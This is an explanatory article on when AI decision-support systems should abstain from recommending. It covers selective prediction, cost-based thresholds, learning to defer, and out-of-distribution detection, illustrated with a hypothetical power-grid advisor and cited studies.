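# When an AI advisor should decline to recommend rather than extrapolate

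## What does it mean for an AI advisor to decline?

An AI advisor examines a case and recommends what to do, and a person makes the decision. It might suggest a dose to a nurse, or suggest that a fraud analyst block a payment. Most such systems recommend something every time, but some can decline, or abstain, when they cannot support a recommendation well enough. Researchers have studied this ability since at least 1970, mostly under the name "reject option". It differs from a chatbot's refusal to help with something harmful, where the system could answer but its makers prefer that it does not.

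A hypothetical AI advisor helps operators in the control room of a power grid. Every line in the grid has a thermal limit, and operators watch how close the flow on each line comes to it. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) explains that a line that stays overloaded may disconnect. Its power then shifts to other lines and may overload those too. Operators can often prevent this by switching, which means changing the connections inside a substation so that power spreads differently across the network. Switching is cheap, but there are many possible changes to choose from. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) ran a competition on a modest simulated grid that still offered more than 70,000 discrete actions. An advisor that has learned from thousands of past and simulated days can narrow these down to one.

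Three cases reach the advisor in one week. On Monday afternoon, strong sun pushes a power line to 97% of its limit. The training data include thousands of such afternoons, and splitting substation B relieved the line in nearly all of them, so the advisor recommends splitting B. On Wednesday evening, the same line is at 97% again while a weather front approaches. If the wind rises, splitting B is right. If it drops, splitting B would overload a neighbouring line, and the operator should reconfigure substation C instead. The training data include hundreds of evenings like this. The wind rose on about half of them and dropped on the rest, and nothing in the advisor's inputs distinguishes the two groups. On Friday, a flood has knocked out two substations, and power is flowing through the region in the opposite direction from usual. No day in the training data resembles this one, but the advisor's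 model still returns "split B" with 94% confidence.

Monday's case is familiar, Wednesday's is ambiguous and Friday's is novel.

### Why a model has an answer for everything

A trained model is a formula with fixed numbers in it, so it returns an output for any input of the right format. Suppose a simple model has learned, from days with 0 to 400 megawatts of solar power, that the loading of a line is 40% plus 0.1 percentage points per megawatt. At 300 megawatts it gives 70%, and many training days support that figure. At 900 megawatts it gives 130%, and no training days support it. Extrapolation means giving an output for a case that the training data do not support. The answer may happen to be right, but if the true relation bends somewhere past 400 megawatts, the model could not have learned that from its data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field by Hendrickx,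 Perini and colleagues (2021), counts always returning a prediction as a drawback of the standard model.

A model's confidence figure alone is not a reliable basis for declining. A model that picks among fixed actions usually gives each a raw score, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 94% for the first action and 6% for the other two together. No share is set aside for the possibility that the case is unlike anything in the training data. In a simple linear model, doubling every input value can double the scores to 8, 2 and 0, which raises the confidence in the first action to 99.7%. Confidence can therefore rise as cases get further from the training data.

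Wednesday's difficulty is different, because more evenings of the same sort would not settle it. Hendrickx and colleagues give two causes of ambiguity. The recorded inputs may not determine the outcome, often because an important one is missing (here, a sharper wind forecast). Or the model may be too simple for the true relation, like a straight line drawn through a curve. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, use "ambiguity" only for the first cause and treat the second as a reason to hand the case to a different model. The distinction matters to whoever maintains the advisor, because the first cause calls for better inputs and the second for a better model.

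Inputs can also be unfamiliar to a model for more ordinary reasons than a flood. A sensor may break and send meaningless data, the world may slowly drift away from the training data, or someone may construct an input to mislead the model. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a health system that withholds its predictions for patients younger than any it was trained on.

### Advisors and automated systems

The control-room advisor never moves a switch itself. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has a tool of this kind. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes how it computes some 20 to 30 switching plans the evening before and leaves the final choice to the operator. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) places the tool at the human end of a scale from full human control to full AI control.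 It also lists uncertainty quantification among the things the tool still needs, and a tool that cannot measure its own uncertainty has little basis for declining.

Other systems decide most cases themselves and pass the rest to people. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that scores wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti between 0 and 1 for the presence of an animal. The model classifies the clear cases and sends photographs with scores in a middle band to people. The team chose a band that covered 1% of the photographs, so nobody checks the other 99%.

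When an AI advisor declines, the decision stays with the person who already had it, whereas a system that sorts photographs gives someone a new task when it declines. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) models withholding advice as equivalent to recommending the person's own first judgement. The sorter's errors also go straight into the results, while an advisor's errors do damage only when the person follows the advice. People are prone to follow even wrong advice, a tendency called automation bias, which *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) examined in 259 clinicians.

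The line between the two is not fixed for any given tool. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, describe an intermediate role in which the AI is a peer and some rule combines its judgement with the human's. A tool can also move from one role to the other. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, reports that Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, had a decision-support tool for buying the reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance, but operators hardly used it. Between January and May 2025 the company turned it into an autopilot that activates the reserve by itself. Reliability that was good enough for suggestions operators could ignore may be too low once the tool acts by itself.

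### The forms that declining can take

The simplest way for an AI advisor to decline is to send no message, but silence is also the hardest response to interpret. It can mean that no action is needed. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) notes that doing nothing is often the best control when a grid is far from its limits. Silence can also mean that the advisor cannot determine what to recommend, or that its advice is unlikely to help. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) designed a system that gives advice only when it is likely to benefit the user.

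When a consumer health device gives no warning, the user may still have the condition it checks for. Apple (2025) tested a watch feature that looks for signs of high blood pressure, with a threshold chosen to keep false alarms rare. It notified 241 of the 585 participants who had the condition, or 41.2%. Of the 1,523 participants who got no notification, 344 (23%) had high blood pressure, in a sample that deliberately included people at raised risk. When the FDA (2018), the US medical regulator, classified an earlier feature for irregular heart rhythms, it warned that the lack of a notification does not rule out disease. That feature collects data only while the wearer is still, so an active wearer may get no notification because the watch had too little data to analyse.

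A blank screen can also mean that the software has stopped. On 14 August 2003, the day of the blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, the alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy stalled. Three high-voltage lines failed between 15:05 and 15:42, and the operators received no alarms. At times that afternoon, paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens stayed at the last valid measurement. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the operators did not know that an absence of alarms no longer indicated safe conditions.

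An explicit "no recommendation" removes most of this doubt, provided the advisor has a separate message for "no action needed", which is itself a recommendation and can be wrong. The message can also include a reason. "Inputs unlike any in the training data" would lead Friday's operator to run different checks than "two actions equally likely to work". Marot and colleagues contrast this active warning with a passive approach, in which the system attaches a confidence level to every suggestion and the user works out what to do with it. Under the passive approach, a system that shows "split B, 51%" on Wednesday evening is still giving a recommendation.

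The advisor can also keep helping without giving a single answer. For Wednesday, it could list two options and the wind conditions that favour each. A list doesn't always signal doubt, though. TenneT's tool offers many plans because its objectives conflict. A plan with lower line loadings may need more switching, and the operator has to weigh one against the other. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for airline pilots who must divert to another airport. One version recommends up to three airports, while another recommends none and highlights possible problems at each airport, such as a wet runway.

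Asking for missing data works best when a case is ambiguous, because the advisor can name what would resolve it. Zhang and colleagues mention a proposed redesign of a hospital tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which the system suggests laboratory tests that would reduce the uncertainty. Asking is less useful on Friday, when the operator could supply every reading and the model would still have nothing to compare them with.

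In the last form, a handover or deferral, the advisor abstains and directs the case to a particular person or system. Papers use "defer" loosely, and in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) it means only that the AI refrains from advising. A handover has to leave time to act. In the grid competition, the software ran the simulated network itself and had to alert a human when it lacked confidence. An alarm in the last ten minutes before a blackout earned no credit.

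The term "abstention" covers both asking for more information and handing the case to a person. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested how systems choose between them. They created 200 snapshots by revealing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence on each of 50 synthetic patients. For each snapshot, three language models could diagnose, ask for one more item or hand the patient to a clinician. At least two of the models disagreed on 137 of the 200 snapshots. One model, from the Qwen family, asked for more evidence in half of the snapshots that already contained all of it. The dataset does not record which choice was right, and the models ran under different settings, so the results cannot be used to rank them. The results do suggest that choosing what to do instead of answering is a separate skill, and that counting abstentions alone would not measure it.

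### Coverage, selective risk and the threshold

Selective prediction is the standard formal description of declining. Ruggieri and Pugnana define a selective predictor as a pair (*f*, *g*). The model *f* takes a case *x* and returns an output, here a switching action. The selection rule *g* returns 1 if the system should show that output and 0 if it should abstain. Usually, *g* returns 1 when the model's confidence is above an abstention threshold τ.

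Two quantities describe how such a pair performs. Coverage is the share of cases that get a recommendation, E[*g*(X)]. Selective risk is the average loss on those cases alone, E[ℓ(*f*(X), Y) · *g*(X)] / E[*g*(X)], where Y is the right answer and the loss ℓ can be as simple as 1 for a wrong recommendation and 0 for a right one. Suppose that engineers replay 1,000 past cases through the invented advisor and that 160 of its recommendations turn out wrong. Different thresholds would have given these results:

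| Threshold | Recommendations shown | Coverage | Wrong ones shown | Selective risk | Right ones withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% | 160 | 16% | 0 |
| 60% | 900 | 90% | 110 | 12% | 50 |
| 80% | 700 | 70% | 50 | 7% | 190 |
| 90% | 500 | 50% | 20 | 4% | 360 |

Designers can use the table to choose a threshold by starting from either the share of bad recommendations they can tolerate or the share of cases that need advice. A control room that tolerates at most 8% bad recommendations would choose a threshold of 80% and get advice in seven cases out of ten. One that needs advice in nine cases out of ten would choose 60% and accept a risk of 12%. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the usual way to display this trade-off, which is to plot the error rate against the share of cases rejected.

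An operator can rely on a threshold of 80% only if the advisor is calibrated, that is, if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Li and colleagues point out that many models are overconfident. If only 65 of every 100 recommendations made at 80% confidence were right, an operator would see 35 errors instead of the expected 20. Even a calibrated advisor may be unable to tell which of its recommendations are right. If it gave 84% confidence to each of the 1,000 cases above, it would be perfectly calibrated, since it is right on 840 of them, but no threshold could separate its good advice from its bad.

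Calibration is also a property of a set of cases, and Friday's flood is outside that set. A confidence threshold of 80% stops Wednesday's recommendation, which has a confidence near 50%, but allows Friday's, at 94%. Hendrickx and colleagues describe another selection rule, a separate filter that compares the input with the training data before the model runs. This filter can stop Friday's case, but it can't detect Wednesday's low confidence because it doesn't use the model's output.

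The last columns of the table show the two errors that any threshold trades against each other, bad advice given and good advice withheld. At 80%, the advisor gives 50 bad recommendations and withholds 190 good ones. These counts don't measure harm, because the operator may catch some of the bad advice and may not need some of the good advice. If the operator would have found the right action unaided in 150 of the 190 cases, only the other 40 are missed guidance, meaning cases where the recommendation would have improved the decision. Raising the threshold to 90% would prevent 30 bad recommendations and withhold another 170 good ones. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much harm each error does, and C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 how to derive a threshold from those harms.

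## When is no recommendation better than an uncertain one?

Chow's rule weighs the expected cost of showing a recommendation against the cost of abstaining. Suppose that a wrong recommendation costs 10, no recommendation costs 2 and a right one costs 0. A recommendation with probability *p* of being right then costs 10 × (1 − *p*) on average. At *p* = 0.7 that comes to 3, so abstaining is cheaper. At *p* = 0.9 it comes to 1, so recommending is cheaper. The two costs are equal at 0.8. In general, the advisor should recommend when

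*p* > 1 − (cost of abstaining ÷ cost of an error).

*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the derivation to Chow's 1957 work. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a version for errors of different sizes, in which the advisor abstains whenever the expected loss from its best recommendation exceeds the loss from abstaining.

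The 1,000 replayed cases from the control room lead to the same threshold, 80%, which gives the lowest total loss of those compared. With no threshold, 160 errors produce a loss of 1,600. A 60% threshold leaves 110 errors and 100 abstentions, for a loss of 1,300. The loss falls to 1,100 at 80% and rises to 1,200 at 90%.

An advisor choosing between two actions should never abstain if the loss from abstaining is 5 or more. The more likely action is right at least half the time, so its expected loss is at most 5.

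### What abstaining costs

The 2 in this example is arbitrary. The penalty for abstaining might be the wage of the person who looks at the picture, in the case of a system that sorts photographs. When an advisor abstains, the penalty is the user's expected error plus the effort of deciding alone.

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 10 and the user's effort in deciding alone counts as a loss of 1. If the user is right 70% of the time, abstaining has an expected loss of 10 × 0.3 + 1 = 4, so the advisor should recommend only when its confidence is above 0.6. If the user is right 95% of the time, the expected loss from abstaining falls to 1.5, and the confidence threshold rises to 0.85.

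Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) derived the general formula in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* A right decision scores 1, a wrong one scores −β, and solving the task alone subtracts λ. A user who is right with probability *a* should accept a recommendation when its confidence is at least *a* − λ/(1 + β). In the example, the gap between a right and a wrong decision, 1 + β, is 10, so the threshold is 0.1 below the user's own accuracy. An advisor slightly less accurate than its user can still be worth following, because following it saves work.

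Here are the total costs for the 1,000 replayed cases, assuming that the operator follows every recommendation shown:

| Threshold | Abstaining costs a fixed 2 | User right 70% of the time | User right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 60% | 1,300 | 1,500 | 1,250 |
| 80% | 1,100 | 1,700 | 950 |
| 90% | 1,200 | 2,200 | 950 |

The less accurate operator does best when advised in nine cases out of ten. For the more accurate operator, thresholds of 80% and 90% give equal results, because the 200 recommendations between them were right 85% of the time, which is exactly the break-even point.

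Bansal and colleagues assume that the user is equally accurate on every case, which is rarely true. On Wednesday evening, the advisor's "split B" had a 50% chance of being right because the wind might rise or drop. An operator who knows no more about the wind than the advisor does is also right half the time. Abstaining then has an expected loss of 5 + 1 = 6, compared with 5 for the recommendation, so the advisor should show it. If the operator can ring the weather service and be right 90% of the time, the expected loss from abstaining falls to 2, and the advisor should withhold its recommendation. Ambiguity in the advisor's data therefore justifies abstaining only if the user has a better way to decide.

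Bansal and colleagues also assume that the user reads the confidence figure correctly and picks the option with the better expected outcome. Such a user could apply the threshold without help, so the advisor could show every recommendation. The case for abstaining therefore depends on people misreading the figure or choosing badly. Noti and Chen reanalyzed data from an earlier experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would break their release terms. In 36% of the predictions, the person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's, and in 32% of those cases the person made their estimate worse after seeing the algorithm's figure.

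### Comparing the advisor with the user

*Learning to defer* replaces the fixed penalty for abstaining with the performance of the person who takes over. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) trained models to minimise their own loss on the cases they answer plus the person's loss on the cases they pass on. They proved that this reduces to a fixed penalty when the person's expected loss is the same on every case. Their example is a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Under a fixed penalty, it would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

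Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the objective as

E[ ℓ(X, Y, *h*(X)) · 1{*r*(X) = 0} + ℓ_exp(X, Y, M) · 1{*r*(X) = 1} ].

Here *h* is the model, M is the expert's answer, *r* equals 1 when the system defers, and ℓ and ℓ_exp are the losses from the model's answer and the expert's answer. If all errors count equally and consulting the expert adds no loss, the best rule is to defer when the model's highest probability for any answer is no greater than the expert's chance of being right on that case. A model with 75% confidence should defer to an expert who is right 80% of the time on such cases, but a model with 55% confidence should answer if the expert would be right only 50% of the time. No single confidence threshold could produce both decisions, because the system defers at the higher confidence and answers at the lower one.

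*Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) describes later research on choosing among several experts and on deferring only part of a task. In all these versions the system decides who answers, which an advisor cannot do.

### Comparing the user with and without advice

An advisor should decide whether to make a recommendation based on how much it would change the user's expected loss. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) define this change as *r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*), the user's risk on case *x* without the information minus the risk with it. They prove that the best policy shows information where this difference is positive or, if the system can only show information a limited share of the time, only where the difference is largest.

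*The Value of AI Advice* breaks the risk with advice into parts. The user decides first, and then sees a recommendation that may conflict with that decision. Let *q* be the chance that the recommendation is right, *h* the chance that the user's own decision is right and *a* the chance that the user switches. If an error costs 10 and resolving the conflict costs α, the expected loss with advice is

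10*a*(1 − *q*) + 10(1 − *a*)(1 − *h*) + α.

Without advice it is 10(1 − *h*). Advising is therefore worthwhile when 10*a*(*q* − *h*) is greater than α. If α is 1 and the user accepts half of all conflicting advice, the recommendation's chance of being right must be more than 20 percentage points higher than that of the user's decision. If an operator prefers C with a 35% chance of being right, and the advisor would recommend B with a 50% chance, the gap is only 15 points and the advisor should abstain. If the user accepts only one in ten conflicting recommendations, no gap is large enough.

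In Bansal and colleagues' formula, effort counts in favour of advice because the user can follow a recommendation instead of studying the case. Here it counts against advice because the user has already studied the case, and considering a recommendation adds work. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using AI findings because weighing them was too burdensome.

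An advisor can be more accurate than the user and still not improve the user's decisions. Suppose the advisor would be right 85% of the time on some type of case and the user 70%, but the user distrusts the advisor and ignores it. If the system could decide these cases by itself, it should not defer to the user. But if it can only advise, it should abstain, because its recommendation would take time to read and change nothing.

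An advisor that is less accurate than the operator should still recommend if its advice would make the operator more accurate. For example, the advisor may be right 65% of the time and the operator 70%, but the operator could be right 80% of the time by combining the advisor's information about power flows with their own knowledge of where repair crews are working. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs an extreme case, in which a machine has one piece of information about a patient and an expert has another. If, for instance, a treatment works only when the two pieces agree, no rule that assigns each case to either the machine or the expert can be right more than half the time, but a system that uses both pieces can.

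How much the two comparisons differ depends on how well the user judges advice. In simulations, *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) found that advising on every case was best if the user accepted advice only when it helped and resolving conflicts added no burden. Under those conditions, an advisor has no reason to abstain, even where it is much less accurate than the user.

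Predictions can make real users less accurate. Giacchetta and colleagues used data on 1,000 emails that people had sorted into legitimate and fraudulent, either alone or with a model's prediction. People were right about 79% of the time alone and 76% with a prediction on every email. A policy that showed predictions on the emails that looked hardest never beat showing none, because predictions don't necessarily help on hard emails. A policy trained on the estimated benefit of showing a prediction reached 81% when it could show predictions on up to 30% of emails. When people labelled noisy images in a second task, accuracy was 77% without help, 85% with help on every image and 86% under the best learned policy. In both tasks, the learned policy was only one or two percentage points more accurate than always helping or never helping, whichever was better.

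Estimating how much advice helps requires decisions on the same kinds of cases from people who saw the advice and people who did not. Few organisations have both. Learning to defer needs only the unaided decisions. Noti and Chen also trained on unaided decisions, although they aimed to advise only when it helps. They labelled each of 6,250 past predictions "advise" if the algorithm had been more accurate than the unaided person, which is the same comparison used in deferral.

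The algorithm's accuracy was a reasonably good guide to whether advising helped. In an experiment with 1,096 participants, a learned policy decided when to give advice and did so on 37% of predictions. Participants advised this way scored 0.781 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.770 for people who saw advice every time and 0.719 for people who saw none. When participants' first estimate differed from the advice, they switched to the exact estimate advised about 74% of the time. Accuracy would have been a poor guide if they had mostly ignored the advice.

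### False alarms, misses and delay

So far all errors have counted equally. Suppose instead that an advisor tells a nurse whether to start treatment for sepsis, and that a missed case counts as a loss of 10, an unnecessary treatment as 2 and abstaining as 1. If the probability of sepsis is *s*, the average loss is 2 × (1 − *s*) from recommending treatment and 10 × *s* from recommending against it. Recommending treatment has a lower average loss than abstaining when *s* is above 50%, and recommending against it does when *s* is below 10%. Between 10% and 50% the advisor should abstain.

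The two recommendations therefore need different thresholds. The advisor should show "treat" at 55% confidence and withhold "do not treat" at 85%. Errors in the probabilities are another reason for separate thresholds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a threshold for each class.

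An advising policy trained for overall accuracy can shift errors towards the more harmful kind. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who always saw advice wrongly rated 38% of the defendants who kept to their release terms as high-risk, and missed 42% of those who broke them. Under the learned policy, false alarms fell to 23% but misses rose to 51%. Because about a third of the defendants broke their terms, the learned policy does less harm than always showing advice, at the study's cut-off, only if a miss is less than about three times as harmful as a false alarm.

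The relative harm of different errors also affects whether a person's knowledge is worth asking for. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, paired a chest X-ray model with five radiologists on five conditions, for 25 combinations, and estimated how often a radiologist's reading would change the best action. When false alarms and misses counted equally, the threshold between actions was a 50% probability of disease, and readings changed some actions in all 25 combinations. When a false alarm counted five times as much as a miss, the threshold rose to 83% and readings changed actions in only 7. Even among the tenth of cases where model and radiologist disagreed most, an average of 97.4% would have led to the same action. Abstaining in order to use the radiologists' knowledge would have gained almost nothing, even though they knew just as much as before.

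Waiting can be harmful too. Mozannar and Sontag allow an extra penalty for deferring, *c*(*x*), which varies from case to case and can include harm from delay. The system then defers only if the expert's chance of being right exceeds the model's by at least *c*(*x*), measured as a fraction of the penalty for an error.

On Wednesday, abstaining carried a loss of 2 if the operator could ring the weather service. Suppose the call takes ten minutes and the line has a 40% chance of disconnecting in that time, at a loss of 10. The delay adds an expected loss of 4, so abstaining now carries a loss of 6 and the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The advisor should now show its 50% recommendation. If the operator can undo the switch with little loss, it makes sense to split B at once and ring afterwards.

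### When nobody knows the costs

One objection is that nobody can supply these numbers. Franc and colleagues note that errors and abstentions may be measured in different physical units, and Ruggieri and Pugnana say that how bad it is to abstain depends heavily on context. In a hospital, the nurse bears the effort and the patient bears the harm, and they may disagree about how much effort is justified to prevent a given harm.

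The rule requires less information than the objection implies. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) points out that, for treatment decisions, only the ratio of the costs matters, and the threshold encodes it. Anyone who sets a threshold therefore assumes a ratio, even unintentionally. The control room that tolerated 8% bad recommendations chose a threshold of 80%, which makes sense if an error is five times as costly as an abstention. The one that wanted advice in nine out of ten cases chose 60%, which implies a ratio of 2.5.

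A rough range for the ratio settles most cases. Suppose the operators agree only that an error is between five and ten times as bad as an abstention. The right threshold is then between 80% and 90%. Of the 1,000 replayed cases, the advisor should recommend in 500 and abstain in 300 whatever the exact ratio. Only the 200 in between depend on the choice of threshold, and choosing the wrong one adds fairly little to the total loss from errors and abstentions. If the true ratio is five, a threshold of 90% leads to 9% more loss than one of 80%. If it is ten, a threshold of 80% leads to 14% more loss than one of 90%. Showing every recommendation would lead to 45% more loss than the better threshold in the first case and 129% more in the second.

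A range of plausible thresholds is also enough to compare two advisors. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows how to average a model's net benefit (its gains minus its weighted harms) over such a range. The calculation moves any prediction outside the range to the nearest end, so it ignores differences that could not affect a decision at any threshold in the range.

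An advisor can rank which cases to decline first even when the penalty for abstaining is unknown. Franc and colleagues proved that the same strategy is optimal whether the designer fixes that penalty, a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage. The advisor ranks cases by expected loss and abstains on those with the highest, and the penalty affects only how many cases it declines.

This result assumes that abstaining does the same harm in every case. If some cases are much easier for the user than others, cases have to be ranked by the difference that advice makes, not by the advisor's expected loss. The ranking also depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. In the sepsis example, "do not treat" at 85% confidence has a higher expected loss than "treat" at 55%, but the order would reverse if the two errors were equally harmful. It is therefore safer for a hospital to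 be vague about the harm of abstaining than about the relative harm of the two errors.

A wrong estimate of the probability *p* can do more damage than a vague estimate of how bad an error or an abstention would be. Under Chow's rule, the advisor would have withheld Friday's "split B" recommendation, made with misplaced 94% confidence, only if an error were about 17 times as bad as an abstention.

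## How can a system tell that a case is unlike its training data?

Friday's flood passed the confidence threshold, so to catch cases like it, the advisor also needs a score for how familiar each case is. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection. The advisor abstains if the familiarity score falls below a threshold. Designers rarely have novel cases to set this threshold with, so they usually choose one that accepts a fixed share of familiar cases, often 95%. At 95%, the advisor wrongly abstains on one familiar case in 20.

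### How the main scores work

The simplest score is the highest probability that the model gives to any answer. For Friday's case that is 94%, which looks familiar.

The energy score uses the model's raw scores before they become percentages. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw scores. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the first action 94% and have an energy of log(e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 4.07. Raw scores of 10, 7 and 6 give it the same 94%, but their energy is 10.07, because energy keeps the overall size of the scores that is lost in converting to percentages. If familiar afternoons usually have an energy near 10, a value of 4.07 is a reason to suspect that this one is unlike the training data.

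Distance scores compare the new case with the training cases directly. A neural network processes an input in layers, and the numbers in the last layer before the output, called features, act as a summary of the input. The most common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, write as

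*d*(*x*, *c*) = (φ(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(*x*) − μ_c).

Here φ(*x*) is the list of features, μ_c is the average of those features over training cases with answer *c*, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they move together. The detector uses the distance to the nearest of these averages. Suppose two features normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A case two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 4.2, while a case two above on one and two below on the other has a distance of 80. Each value in the second case is unremarkable by itself, but the combination is very rare. Another version instead measures the distance to the closest individual training cases.

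A density model estimates how likely each possible input is under the training data, and the detector flags inputs with a low likelihood.

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task, and its score is how much they disagree. Suppose the models' average prediction is 50% for B and 50% for C. If every model says 50–50, they agree that the case is ambiguous. If half of them are certain of B and the other half are certain of C, the average is the same but the disagreement is as large as it can be. The standard formula separates the two, using entropy as the measure of uncertainty:

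entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement.

In bits, the first ensemble has 1 = 1 + 0 and the second has 1 = 0 + 1. Ensembles therefore promise to tell Wednesday's ambiguity from Friday's novelty, provided that the models really do disagree on novel cases. (With language models, a common substitute is to ask one model the same question several times.)

### Why confidence can grow far from the data

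Doubling the inputs of a simple linear model can raise its confidence, and many neural networks behave the same way once their inputs are scaled up enough. These networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for almost any input *x* and any ε > 0, there is a factor α such that the network gives some answer a probability of at least 1 − ε on the input α*x*.

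The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. As α grows, the input moves outwards in a straight line and eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, every raw score changes at a constant rate. If the score for B rises by 3 for each unit of α and the score for C by 2, the gap between them grows by 1 per unit. If B and C are the only actions, a gap of 5 gives B a probability of 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

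The theorem has four conditions:

- The network's output must be piecewise linear in its input, which holds for ReLU networks with the usual convolutional, residual and pooling layers.
- Within a region, no two answers may have raw scores that respond identically to the input. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak requirement.
- The result holds for almost every direction, so there may be rare exceptions.
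- The inputs must be able to grow without limit.

The last condition fails for images, because pixel values have a fixed range. Power flows have no fixed range, but physics limits them, and the theorem doesn't give the distance at which confidence becomes high, so it doesn't prove that Friday's 94% was inevitable. Still, the theorem shows that a system can't rely on confidence to fall as cases get stranger.

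Dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, does not help because the gap still grows without limit. Energy can fail too: doubling the raw scores 4, 1 and 0 raises it from 4.07 to 8.00, which makes the case look more familiar. The problem depends on the type of network, however. Hein and colleagues also showed that a network of radial basis functions, whose units respond only near particular training examples, gives all answers nearly equal probability far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a specially designed class can prevent extreme confidence in ordinary networks.

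### Where the other scores fail

A distance score can only use differences that the network has learned to represent. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so the two had very similar features. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a random familiar case as more familiar than a random novel one 53.7% of the time (a measure called AUROC), compared with 50% for guessing.

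Scores based on a model's outputs also poorly distinguish ambiguous cases from novel ones. Some photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, show several objects and fit several labels. Models' outputs for these photographs are uncertain even though the photographs come from the same source as the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues found that such scores separated these photographs from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of novel ones on average.

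A less obvious problem with density models is that low density shows that a reading is rare among familiar cases, but not that it is more common among novel ones. Suppose familiar readings follow a bell curve centred on 0, and novel readings follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar readings gives −2 and +2 the same density, so a detector that relies on density must treat them alike. Yet +2 is about seven times as likely under the novel curve as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times less likely. When Li, Lu and colleagues deliberately worsened a density model of ImageNet features, its detection of novel images improved.

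Disagreement among the models in an ensemble becomes less useful for detecting unfamiliar cases as training data accumulate. With enough familiar data, all the models converge on the same answer, and they may also agree where they have no data. Random forests, which average many decision trees, have a similar weakness. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) plotted the spread of the trees' predictions and found that it stayed constant however far a new case was outside the range of the training data.

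### Novel cases and wrong answers

Even a perfect novelty detector would not be a perfect error detector. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 replayed control-room cases were novel, and that the advisor's recommendations turned out as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 790 | 110 | 900 |
| Novel | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

An advisor that abstained on every novel case and no others would prevent 50 of the 160 errors and withhold 50 correct recommendations. Its selective risk would fall from 16% to 12%. The 60% confidence threshold gave the same results. Recommendations on novel cases are wrong about four times as often as on familiar ones, but most errors occur on familiar cases because those are much more common.

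Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector on image classifiers to measure how many of the classifiers' errors it would miss. In 18 experiments, the novel images belonged to categories the classifier did not have, so it always got them wrong. In most of these experiments, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on familiar images.

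When the category stays the same and only the conditions change, a novelty detector also discards correct answers. As Guérin and colleagues brightened test photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and 37.9%. The photographs don't become novel at any obvious step. A detector that rejected every photograph from the 80.4% step on would discard a group in which the classifier got four out of five right.

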